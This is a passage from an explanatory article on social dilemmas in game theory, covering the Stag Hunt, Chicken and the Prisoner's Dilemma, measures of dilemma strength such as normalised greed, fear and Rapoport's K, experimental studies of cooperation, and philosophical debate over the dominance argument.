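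q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, R − T and S − P are both negative, so C is worse for every q. In the other two games they have opposite signs, and C and D are equally good when q equals

q* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

In the Stag Hunt, C is better if q is above this threshold. In Chicken, C is better if q is below it. The threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order:

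| Game | T | R | P | S | q* | C is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, as before | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | q > 1/3 |
| Stag Hunt, riskier | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | q > 2/3 |
| Chicken, as before | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | q < 1/3 |
| Chicken, Runestone Academy | 10 | 0 | −100 | −1 | 0.91 | q < 0.91 |

With Runestone Academy's payoffs for Chicken, a driver should drive on only if at least 91 per cent sure that the other will swerve. In the riskier Stag Hunt, a hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other hunter will help is at least two thirds. But the other hunter is making the same calculation, so each hunter's prediction depends on what the other expects.

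Van Lange and colleagues add that a player may also defect in a Stag Hunt because they care more about beating the other player than about getting a high payoff. However, such a player ranks the outcomes differently and so is no longer playing a Stag Hunt.

In Cooney's model, q corresponds to the share of cooperators within a group. If only competition within the group matters, cooperators in the Stag Hunt take over the group if their share starts above q* and die out if it starts below. In Chicken, the share moves towards q* from either side. With the earlier Chicken payoffs, a third of the group ends up cooperating and the average payoff is 5/3, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated. But in the Stag Hunt, any amount of competition between groups eventually spreads cooperation through the whole population, provided that some groups start out close to full cooperation.

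When two drivers play Chicken once, the game has two equilibria in which only one driver swerves and a third in which each swerves with probability q*. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* points out that choosing among them requires a further criterion. Whether Chicken counts as a social dilemma can depend on that choice, since Stark describes a social dilemma as a game with an equilibrium that is not Pareto efficient. The first two equilibria are efficient because the driver who doesn't swerve gets the highest payoff in the game. The third is inefficient because both drivers would do better if both swerved.

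### Risk dominance

A player with no idea what the other will do might treat both choices as equally likely. D is then better than C if (T + P)/2 is greater than (R + S)/2, or

T + P > R + S

In the Stag Hunt, mutual defection is risk-dominant exactly when this condition holds. The condition is equivalent to P − S > R − T, so a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than by defecting on a cooperator. It also means that q* is above 1/2.

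In the first Stag Hunt in the table, T + P is 4 and R + S is 5, so mutual cooperation is risk-dominant. In the riskier one, T + P is 5 and R + S is 4, so mutual defection is risk-dominant, even though it gives each player only 2 and mutual cooperation gives each 4. Mutual defection is risk-dominant in half of all Stag Hunts with payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution, because P − S and R − T are equally likely to be the larger gap.

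The inequality T + P > R + S holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma, since T > R and P > S. In Chicken, it holds exactly when driving on is the better choice against a driver who is equally likely to swerve or drive on. It doesn't determine which driver should swerve, because the two equilibria in which one driver swerves are mirror images.

### Machine learning and unequal players

Macy and Flache's conditions are now common in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. These environments resemble video games, and no single move amounts to cooperating or defecting. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* explains that Joel Leibo and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by sorting whole policies (rules for choosing moves) into cooperative and defecting ones. The rewards the policies earn against each other serve as R, P,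 T and S, and if the conditions hold, the game is a "sequential social dilemma". Xu and colleagues state the conditions for players with identical payoffs, while Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, apply them to each player separately. In one of their examples, a prisoner with a previous conviction gets five extra years in every outcome, which leaves that prisoner's incentives unchanged. They also trained programs to collect apples, with some earning three times as much per apple as others. When the training penalised unequal rewards, the low earners either stopped moving or targeted the high earners with a beam that temporarily removed them from the game. Measuring each program's rewards against its own range, along with two other changes, produced more cooperation.

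Demir and colleagues require greed in both players or fear in both. That leaves out games in which one player has only greed and the other only fear. Suppose that Row has Chicken payoffs and Column has Stag Hunt payoffs:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

In every cell, one player would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed, with Row cooperating with probability 1/3 and Column with probability 1/2. Row then averages 2 and Column about 1.67, while mutual cooperation would give them 3 and 5. This game does meet the conditions of Izquierdo and colleagues, because the two players can have different reasons to defect under those conditions.

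### The case for each usage

The main argument for Dawes's narrow definition is that it identifies a single problem. In every game that meets it, players have the same reason to defect, whatever they believe about each other. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* calls the Prisoner's Dilemma the purest description of the problem of cooperation. The narrow definition also requires only a ranking of the outcomes, whereas Macy and Flache's midpoint condition requires cardinal payoffs, and Willis and colleagues' definition also requires the players' payoffs to be on a common scale.

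The games also need different remedies, which is why Bruns separates them. Suppose one player promises to cooperate and the other believes it. In the Stag Hunt, the second player does best by cooperating, and the first then does best by keeping the promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both still do best by defecting. In Chicken, a driver who believes the other will swerve has a reason to drive on. A policy of building trust could therefore succeed in the Stag Hunt, fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma and backfire in Chicken.

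Supporters of a wider definition care more about the result than about how the players reach it. Van Lange and colleagues argue that Chicken and the Stag Hunt keep the essential conflict, because each player is sometimes tempted to defect and both are worse off if both do. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, say only that individual rationality "can lead" to poor outcomes. Peña and Nöldeke point out that Chicken or the Stag Hunt often models a situation in nature or society better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does.

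It can also be hard to tell which game people are playing. In the running example, raising S from 0 to 1.5 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, and raising R from 3 to 6 turns it into a Stag Hunt. Researchers studying a fishery may know that everyone would benefit from restraint and that some crews are tempted to overfish, without knowing the payoffs well enough to tell which of the three games applies. A general term is useful in such cases.

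These are good reasons to have a general term, but conclusions about the Prisoner's Dilemma do not automatically apply to everything it covers. *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics* keeps the distinction by calling the Prisoner's Dilemma the strictest form of a social dilemma. Dawes defines a social dilemma as a game in which, among other things, a player always gets more by defecting. The wider definitions include games where this is false, such as the Stag Hunt, in which a hunter who expects help gets more by cooperating.

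## How severe a dilemma is, and whether people respond to it

When the payoffs T, R, P and S are 10, 9, 1 and 0, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, and each player gains 8 if both cooperate rather than both defect. With Nash's payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10, the gain from defecting is 9 and the gain from mutual cooperation is 2. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the incentive to defect is far larger in Nash's game relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, a difference that can be measured only with cardinal payoffs.

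### Two numbers for every dilemma

Because the zero and the unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, adding a constant to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the players' preferences as they were. Subtracting P from every payoff and then dividing by R − P turns P into 0 and R into 1. T becomes 1 + g and S becomes −f, where

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and f = (P − S)/(R − P)

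Normalised greed (g) and normalised fear (f) are the two gains from defecting, each divided by how much more a player gets from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Two games with the same g and f are the same game on different scales, so g and f completely describe any dilemmatic game.

| T, R, P, S | Normalised greed (g) | Normalised fear (f) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
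| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5, 4, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10, 1, −1, −10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The earlier conditions on payoff sizes are simpler in these units. Gains from switching are equal when g = f, as in a donation game with cost c and benefit b, where both equal c/(b − c). R is at least the midpoint of T and S when g ≤ 1 + f, and P is at most the midpoint when f ≤ 1 + g. Both conditions hold if g and f differ by no more than 1.

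### Rapoport's index

The last column of the table gives an index that Anatol Rapoport proposed in the 1960s:

K = (R − P)/(T − S)

(This K has nothing to do with the noise parameter in the simulations described earlier.) The range from S to T consists of three steps, so T − S = (T − R) + (R − P) + (P − S). Dividing by R − P gives g + 1 + f, and therefore

K = 1/(1 + g + f)

K is close to 1 when greed and fear are both small, and close to 0 when either is very large. In a donation game, K equals (b − c)/(b + c).

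A dilemma is severe in this sense when the incentives to defect are relatively strong, which doesn't always mean that defection does a lot of damage. If R rises from 3 to 4 in the running example, K rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the dilemma is milder, but each player now gets 3 less from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation, instead of 2 less. In *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas*, Arefin, Kabir and colleagues (2020) propose measuring the damage directly, as the difference between the average payoff at the social optimum and at the evolutionary equilibrium. In a donation game with a fixed cost, this deficit grows as normalised greed and fear shrink. They recommend policies that make the deficit larger, because people then have more to gain from changing their behaviour.

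### Games with the same K

The games with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and 5, 4, 2, 0 both have K = 0.4, but the values of greed and fear are swapped. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, object to using K or any other single number for this reason. They simulated players on a square grid who played against their eight neighbours, added up their payoffs and copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour did better. They kept R − P at 8 and varied greed and fear separately, with 1,000 runs for each combination at each of five starting levels of cooperation. Greed and fear had quite different effects on how much cooperation survived, even though the players' copying rule did not distinguish between them. The difference remained when the simulated players were 2,400 large US corporations, connected if they shared a director.

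The two games with K = 0.4 show how this can happen. Suppose that a single defector appears among cooperators on the grid. Its payoff is the highest in the area in either game, so its eight neighbours copy it, producing a block of nine defectors. What happens next depends on the defectors at the corners of the block, who each have five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones:

- With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a corner defector gets 5 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 28. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators gets only 8 × 3 = 24, so the cooperators next to the corner copy the defector, and defection keeps spreading.
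- With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, a corner defector gets 5 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 31, but a cooperator surrounded by cooperators gets 8 × 4 = 32. The block stops growing.

In general, defection spreads beyond the block if 5T + 3P > 8R, or equivalently if g > 0.6. This condition does not depend on fear, because it does not include S.

K can also mislead when the two players have different payoffs. Simpson's experiments tested whether men defect in response to greed and women in response to fear, but the results supported only the part about greed. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* (2005) re-examined these experiments and argues that the game designed to contain fear lacked it because there was no risk of exploitation. If neither player gains by defecting on a cooperator, each has little reason to expect the other to defect. Laboratory studies with an asymmetric game that restored the risk then supported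 the part about fear too. The paper concludes that this kind of game exposes a critical limitation in K. One limitation follows from the formula, which uses only one player's payoffs. A player with T = R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 has a K of 2/3 whoever the partner is. But that player has much more reason to fear exploitation by a partner with the running example's payoffs, for whom defecting is strictly dominant, than by a partner with the same payoffs.

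In some models, however, the payoffs matter only through K. Richter (2019), in *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games*, considers networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours, k, and payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom. Selection then favours cooperation if a number that depends on the network and the positions of the cooperators exceeds 1/K, which equals 1 + g + f. For a single cooperator in a very large network, that number is (k + 1)/(k − 1), so K must be greater than (k − 1)/(k + 1). In a donation game this reduces to b/c > k, so with four neighbours the benefit must be more than four times the cost. K also determines how strongly two players' choices must be correlated for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff.

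### Retaliation in repeated play

In a single play of the game, D is dominant for every positive g and f. The sizes of g and f matter to selfish players only if the game is repeated. Suppose that there is no fixed last round and that each round counts for a fraction d (the discount factor) of the one before. Suppose also that both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever.

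A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A player who defects in the first round gets T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = g/(1 + g)

The threshold is 1/2 for the running example, 9/11 for Nash's game, and 1/9 for the payoffs 10, 9, 1 and 0. It does not depend on S or fear, because a player who is sure the other will start by cooperating does not expect to cooperate alone.

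S matters to a player who is less sure. Suppose that the other player is equally likely to follow the retaliation strategy or to defect in every round. Following the retaliation strategy is then at least as good as always defecting if

R/(1 − d) + S + dP/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d) + P/(1 − d)

which simplifies to R − P ≥ (1 − d)(T − S), or d ≥ 1 − K. In the running example, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. If d is between the two, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who sees the other's strategy as a coin toss would do better to defect.

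Features of a game other than the threshold for equilibrium can change how people play. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, held this threshold constant across groups of different sizes, and cooperation still fell as the number of players rose.

### "Universal scaling"

Evolutionary game theorists arrived at g and f in a different way. Tanimoto and Sagara (2007), in *Relationship between dilemma occurrence and the existence of a weakly dominant strategy*, concluded that whether a two-by-two game is a dilemma depends only on its payoff structure. This line of work produced two measures of dilemma strength, the plain differences T − R and P − S. T − R measures the strength of the "gamble-intending dilemma", in which players try to exploit each other, and P − S measures the strength of the "risk-averting dilemma", in which they try not to be exploited.

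These differences are enough to measure a dilemma's severity when players meet at random in an infinitely large population, because the expected advantage of D depends on no other feature of the payoffs. When the same players meet repeatedly, the other payoff differences matter too. Games with payoffs (T, R, P, S) of (10, 9, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0) both have T − R = P − S = 1, but permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when d is at least 1/9 in the first game and at least 1/2 in the second. In *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games*, Wang, Kokubo and colleagues therefore divided both differences by R − P, which gives g and f.

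Wang and colleagues call this scaling universal because it covers five mechanisms that can promote cooperation: repeated encounters, reputation, kinship, competition between groups, and networks. They proved that in an infinite population where everyone mixes, the conditions for a strategy to be evolutionarily stable depend only on g and f under any of these mechanisms. They obtained a similar result for the chance that one strategy takes over a finite population. In simulations on networks, g and f also worked well, except on highly heterogeneous ones.

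That exception is unsurprising if players add up the payoffs from all their neighbours. Adding 1 to every payoff then gives 10 extra points to a player with ten neighbours and 2 to a player with two, which can change which player others copy. Mobilia (2015), in *Re-parametrizing the dilemmas*, judged the new scaling superior to the older one but noted that it was still unclear how to extend it to asymmetric games.

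The scaling also makes it easier to compare mechanisms. In *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, Ito and Tanimoto (2018) plotted games by fear and greed and calculated how each mechanism moves them. For repeated encounters, they used a payoff matrix with two strategies, retaliation and permanent defection. Greed becomes g − d(1 + g) and fear becomes (1 − d)f. If d is large enough, greed is negative, while fear is smaller but still positive. Retaliation can therefore turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, but it cannot make cooperation dominant. Kinship, networks and competition between groups can make both numbers negative.

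### Early experiments and a meta-study

Defection strictly dominates cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma of any severity. If people cared only about their own winnings and never chose a dominated strategy, nobody would cooperate in a one-shot game, whether K was 0.8 or 0.1.

Much of the early research, including the experiments that Rapoport and Albert Chammah published in 1965, cannot test this because people played the same game repeatedly. A selfish player can have a good reason to cooperate in a repeated game, and that reason depends on the payoffs.

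Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found only seven earlier experiments that deliberately varied the payoffs without repeating the game against the same partner. Several changed two incentives at once. When Charness and colleagues raised R, cooperation increased, but a higher R both reduces greed and makes mutual cooperation more valuable. Engel and Zhurakhovska had each participant play eleven games that differed only in P. Cooperation fell as P rose, perhaps because of greater fear, a smaller benefit from mutual cooperation, or both.

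Ahn and colleagues avoided this problem in 2001 by keeping R and P constant and giving T and S each a high and a low value, which made four games. Greed had a larger effect on cooperation than fear. In a related experiment, Schmidt and colleagues varied R and P across six games and found effects of similar size. But that design cannot separate greed from the benefit of cooperation, because lowering R increases greed and reduces that benefit. In both experiments, participants learned the result of each game before playing the next, and these results influenced their later choices.

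Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Mengel used three indices, each of which expresses a difference as a share of one payoff:

- risk: (P − S)/P
- temptation: (T − R)/T
- efficiency: (R − P)/R

Risk best explained why cooperation differed between one-shot games, while temptation best explained the differences between games with a known number of rounds. In a summary for a general audience, Mengel suggested that policies to reduce the risk of cooperating were more promising than those to reduce temptation.

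Unlike g, f and K, these indices change when a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10 to each payoff in the running example reduces risk from 1 to 0.09, although the game is the same. This is a problem when comparing experiments that pay different show-up fees.

Gächter and colleagues re-analysed the 73 one-shot games in Mengel's data (including some in which people played several rounds with changing partners). Not all of them were strict Prisoner's Dilemmas. In some, P equalled S, so defecting was only weakly dominant, and two were games of Chicken. The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when an index rose by 0.1:

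| Games included | Number | Risk | Temptation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +2.9 |
| T > R > P > S | 66 | −1.4 | +0.5 | +3.6 |
| T > R > P > S and R above the midpoint | 36 | −0.5 | −4.9 | +3.0 |

Removing the games that were not strict dilemmas nearly halved the effect of risk. In the 36 games where R was also above the midpoint, neither risk nor temptation had a statistically significant effect. With only 36 games, the estimate for risk is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the original size, so this result does not refute Mengel's finding. The effect of efficiency, which was the largest in the full data too, is more robust to these exclusions.

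### Changing one incentive at a time

To get clearer evidence, Gächter and colleagues designed eight games in which the three indices varied independently. R was always 500, and mutual cooperation always gave the highest total. In one experiment, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were asked to play all eight. They learned no results until the end, when the computer picked one game for payment. In a later experiment, 1,609 online workers each played just one of the games. The last three columns give the percentage who cooperated:

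| T | P | S | g | f | K | Students, all games | Online, all games | Online, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.24 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 1 | 3.60 | 0.18 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
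| 800 | 400 | 180 | 3 | 2.20 | 0.16 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 3 | 3.60 | 0.13 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

Behaviour varied with the payoffs. Among the students, a quarter always defected and 8 per cent always cooperated, but the other two thirds cooperated in some games and not in others. Across all 24 cooperation rates, an increase of 0.1 in K went with about 3 percentage points more cooperation, though K accounted for only a quarter of the variation.

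Averaging the four games on each side of a comparison shows which incentives made a difference:

| Change in payoffs | Students, all games | Online, all games | Online, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| T rises from 600 to 800 | 41% to 33% | 54% to 44% | 56% to 55% |
| S falls, P unchanged | 38% to 36% | 50% to 48% | 56% to 55% |
| P rises from 200 to 400, S doubles | 42% to 32% | 52% to 46% | 59% to 52% |

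Lowering S, which increases fear, did not significantly change cooperation in any of the three groups. Cooperation fell by between 1 and 3 percentage points, while Mengel's estimate from the full data implies a fall of about 9.

Raising T reduced cooperation substantially among people who played all eight games, but not among those who played only one. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice a high T when they can compare it with a lower one. Before the experiment in which each person played only one game, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), from the same Nottingham research centre, had concluded that temptation affected cooperation most.

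Only the change in P had a significant effect in all three groups. Gächter and colleagues conclude that the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is the most reliable influence. In an earlier trial with 62 participants and 15 games, this gain was also the only one of the three indices with a significant effect.

One reason for caution is that the design keeps the percentage loss from P to S constant, so raising P to reduce R − P from 300 to 100 also doubles P − S. Changing S alone had no effect, so fear is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the comparison does not isolate R − P. Another reason is that, among the online workers, the effect came almost entirely from the games with T = 600. In those games, the higher P reduced average cooperation from about 63 to 49 per cent among people who played one game, and from about 60 to 49 per cent among people who played all eight.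 With T = 800, it made almost no difference to either group.

The two games with T = 600 and P = 400 are unusual because P is above the midpoint of T and S, so a player who cooperates with a defector reduces the pair's total, from 800 to 780 or 640. This may have discouraged people who wanted to maximise the total from cooperating. But Gächter and colleagues did not set out to test that idea, and the students' cooperation fell by similar amounts at both values of T.

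The online workers who played one game may not have been paying close attention to the payoffs. When asked what the other player would do, most expected them to choose whichever option was labeled A.

### Money and preferences

Participants who cooperate in these experiments earn less money than they would by defecting, whatever the other player does. As with Sarah's choice in *Golden Balls*, cooperating violates dominance only if money is all they care about. Gächter and colleagues state that their payoffs are sums of money and make no claim about how these relate to utility.

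Suppose that a player values each unit of the other's money at a fraction a of a unit of their own. Defecting on a cooperator gains the player T − R and costs the other R − S. Defecting on a defector gains P − S and costs the other T − P. Defecting is therefore better only if

- a < (T − R)/(R − S), against a cooperator
- a < (P − S)/(T − P), against a defector

These limits are 0.24 and 0.28 in the first of the eight games, and 0.65 and 0.90 in the last. For a player with a = 0.5, cooperation is therefore strictly dominant in the first game and defection is strictly dominant in the last. Such a player appears to respond to the severity of the dilemma while always choosing the dominant strategy.

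This could also help explain why lowering S had so little effect. If S falls from 90 to 20 in the first game, the limit against a cooperator falls from 0.24 to 0.21, because defecting now does more harm, while the limit against a defector rises from 0.28 to 0.45. A lower S gives altruistic players more reason to cooperate if they expect cooperation and less if they expect defection, and the two effects may partly cancel. Gächter and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that people worry about getting S only if they expect the other player to defect, and that most people who expect this want to defect anyway.

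Other players may dislike inequality. If a player loses β units of satisfaction for each unit by which they are ahead, defecting on a cooperator is worth T − β(T − S). This is less than R if β is greater than (T − R)/(T − S), which is 0.4 in the running example. Defecting is still better against a defector, as long as the player doesn't like being behind. That player does best by matching the other's choice, as in a Stag Hunt, so their decision depends on what they expect the other to do. In all three of Gächter and colleagues' groups, people who thought the other player was 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate were themselves about 4 to 6 points more likely to do so. This is only a correlation, and people who want to cooperate may also be more optimistic about others.

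Concern for the total payoff, for the worse-off player and for equality are hard to tell apart in a symmetric game because, as Shields (2022) points out, all three predict that cooperation will increase with the surplus it produces. People may also cooperate for reasons that don't involve preferences about money, such as feeling good about the act of cooperating or thinking of the two players as a team.

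Researchers could reconcile almost any behaviour with dominance if they could choose the players' preferences after seeing the results, but specific models of preferences can still fail. Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, used a social dilemma in which neither choice was more beneficial, and found high levels of cooperation. Favourable labels, collusion and excessive optimism about others could not explain this, but a standard model of social preferences could. However, changing the payoffs reduced cooperation in ways that the standard model could not explain, so Konovalov and colleagues had to generalise it.

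## What the argument from dominance assumes

Whether someone who cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma is making a mistake depends on the argument that a rational player should defect. The argument has three premises:

1. The payoffs express everything the player cares about.
2. The other player's choice does not depend on the player's own.
3. If one act is better than the alternative whatever the other player chooses, the player should choose it.

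Since T > R and P > S, defecting is better in both cases, so the player should defect.

### Do the payoffs include everything?

In *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae (2015) imagines several prisoners, only one of whom reasons by dominance. A commando stays silent as a matter of honour. Another sees the two prisoners as a team and stays silent because that is better for the team. A third would stay silent if sure the partner would too, but confesses out of fear. Amadae objects that game theory judges acts only by their outcomes, so it has no place for promises, duties or fair play.

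The usual reply is to put these motives into the payoffs. An outcome of a two-by-two game is a pair of acts, so a player's ranking of outcomes can reflect both what each player did and what each received. Suppose that both players in the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) have promised to cooperate, and that breaking the promise lowers a player's satisfaction by k units, so that T becomes 5 − k and P becomes 1 − k. If k is less than 1, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. If k is between 1 and 2, it is Chicken, and if k is more than 2, cooperation is dominant. Amadae's fearful prisoner prefers R to T, as in a Stag Hunt.

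This reply works for any motive that depends only on the two acts, but not for motives that depend on something else, such as whether a player knew the other's choice before acting.

### Does the other's choice depend on one's own?

The philosopher James Joyce gives an example in which dominance reasoning fails. A man offers to "protect" a parked car for 10 dollars. Drivers who refuse always return to a smashed windscreen, which costs 400 dollars to replace, while drivers who pay find their cars intact.

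| | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −410 | −10 |
| **Refuse** | −400 | 0 |

The driver should pay, even though refusing is 10 dollars better in each column, because whether they do determines which column applies. The driver loses 10 dollars by paying and 400 by refusing.

Thelma and Louise are in a different position because they choose at the same time in separate cells. If Louise could see Thelma's choice and was certain to copy it, Thelma would serve one year for denying and five for accusing, and the argument for accusing would fail.

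The second premise also fails between rounds of a repeated game, because players can respond to earlier moves. The two colleagues who played a hundred rounds for Flood and Dresher did not always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash pointed out in comments on a draft of Flood's report that this result did not make it irrational to defect in a single play.

The case is harder when the two choices are correlated although neither affects the other, as with exact replicas or in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument from dominance requires only that neither choice cause the other, or also that neither provide evidence about the other.

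### The sure-thing principle

The third premise applies what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* quotes the story Savage used to introduce it. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He therefore decides to buy without knowing who will win.

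A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can reason in the same way about the other's choice, without estimating how likely cooperation is.

Amadae's team member can accept that defecting is better in both cases and still reject the conclusion, because the team member asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Team reasoning differs from caring about the total payoff. Suppose that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0 values only the sum of the two payoffs. The sum is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one defects. A player who expects the other to defect does best by defecting too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A team reasoner looks for the best pair of acts, which is mutual cooperation, and does their part in it.

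The main difficulty for team reasoning is that neither player can choose both players' acts. A player who does their part while the other reasons individually gets 0. Team reasoning thus seems to need some assurance that the other player also reasons as a team member, and the payoffs don't provide it.

### What a player needs to know

Each player needs to know only their own payoffs, so Row would have the same reason to defect if the other player were irrational, had unknown preferences or chose by tossing a coin.

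The argument needs a further assumption if only one player has a dominant strategy. In the earlier example where Row has the payoffs of the running example and Column has those of a Stag Hunt, Column has a reason to defect only if Row is at least two-thirds likely to defect. The argument therefore has to assume that Column believes Row will act rationally.

That belief can be wrong. Rydval, Ortmann and Ostatnický, in *Three Very Simple Games and What It Takes to Solve Them*, studied guessing games that players can solve by dominance. Only about a third of the participants reasoned in line with dominance, while nearly two thirds reasoned in ways inconsistent with it. Everyone in the first group chose the dominant option, and almost all of them expected others to do the same.

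With more than two strategies, mutual defection can be the only equilibrium even if defection is not dominant. The Encyclopedia gives an example in which each player can cooperate, defect or do neither (N). With the payoffs of the running example, it looks like this:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D | Column plays N |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
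| **Row plays N** | 0, 5 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

D is not dominant, because C yields 5 against N and D yields only 3. But D always yields more than N, so a rational player never chooses N. If each player knows that the other is rational, both can rule out N, which leaves the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who is less sure that the other is rational might reasonably cooperate. If the other plays C with probability q and N with probability n, cooperating is better when 3q + 5n > 4q + 2n + 1, or n > (1 + q)/3, so n must be more than a third.

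Adding a different third strategy, opting out, also stops mutual defection from being an equilibrium. If either player opts out, each gets 2, so the best response to a defector is to opt out and get 2 rather than 1. Mutual opting out is an equilibrium, but it still gives each player less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

### Individual and collective rationality

If both players accept the argument, each gets P instead of R. Rapoport concluded that such a game has two standards of rationality, an individual one met by playing the dominant strategy and a collective one met by playing the strategies that are best for the players together.

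The conflict can also arise between unselfish players. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes two parents who can each either benefit their own child or give the other's child a greater benefit. If each puts their own child first, both children end up worse off than if each parent had helped the other's child. The payoffs are like those in the exchange of caps, except that each parent is trying to help their own child rather than themselves.

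Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone who successfully follows it does worse, by the theory's own standard, than if nobody had followed it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this is true of the theory that each person should do what is best for themselves. But Parfit does not think this refutes the theory, because it concerns what each individual has reason to do, and each individual does succeed, given what the other does. The parents' case is more damaging to a morality that tells everyone to put their own children first, since Parfit argues that a morality should work as a code for a whole group.

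In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that cooperation can be individually rational. He distinguished two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the higher payoff, while a constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate too and defects against everyone else.

Suppose that a share r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, the straightforward maximiser fools the other into cooperating alone with probability q, and otherwise both defect. The expected payoffs are:

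- constrained maximiser: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S)
- straightforward maximiser: P + rq(T − P)

With the payoffs of the running example, constrained maximisers do better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

If constrained maximisers make up half the population, they have to recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them. If they make up a tenth, the ratio has to be above 6.5.

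A player can therefore do better by being a constrained maximiser. Gauthier infers that it is also rational to act like one, which is harder to defend. The second premise fails for the choice of a disposition, because a person's disposition affects how others treat them. But it still holds for the choice of an act if the other player has already decided. A constrained maximiser who cooperates with another gets 3 and could have got 5 by defecting.

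Parfit argues that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In one of his cases, a robber threatens to kill a householder's children unless the householder opens a safe. The householder takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that his actions under its influence are rational.

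The economist Ken Binmore denies that there is any paradox to solve. On his view, payoffs describe how a player would choose. T > R means that the player would defect if they knew the other was going to cooperate, and P > S means that they would defect if they knew the other was going to defect. A player who would cooperate in either case is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Amadae notes that Binmore insists a player would defect even if the other's cooperation were guaranteed.

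This makes the first premise true by definition, so evidence that people cooperate may only show that they are playing a different game. The whole argument is not true by definition, however, because the two inequalities describe choices by players who know the other's move, and players in a Prisoner's Dilemma do not know it. Binmore still needs the sure-thing principle to infer what those players will choose, and people do not always follow that principle.

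### When players learn the other's move

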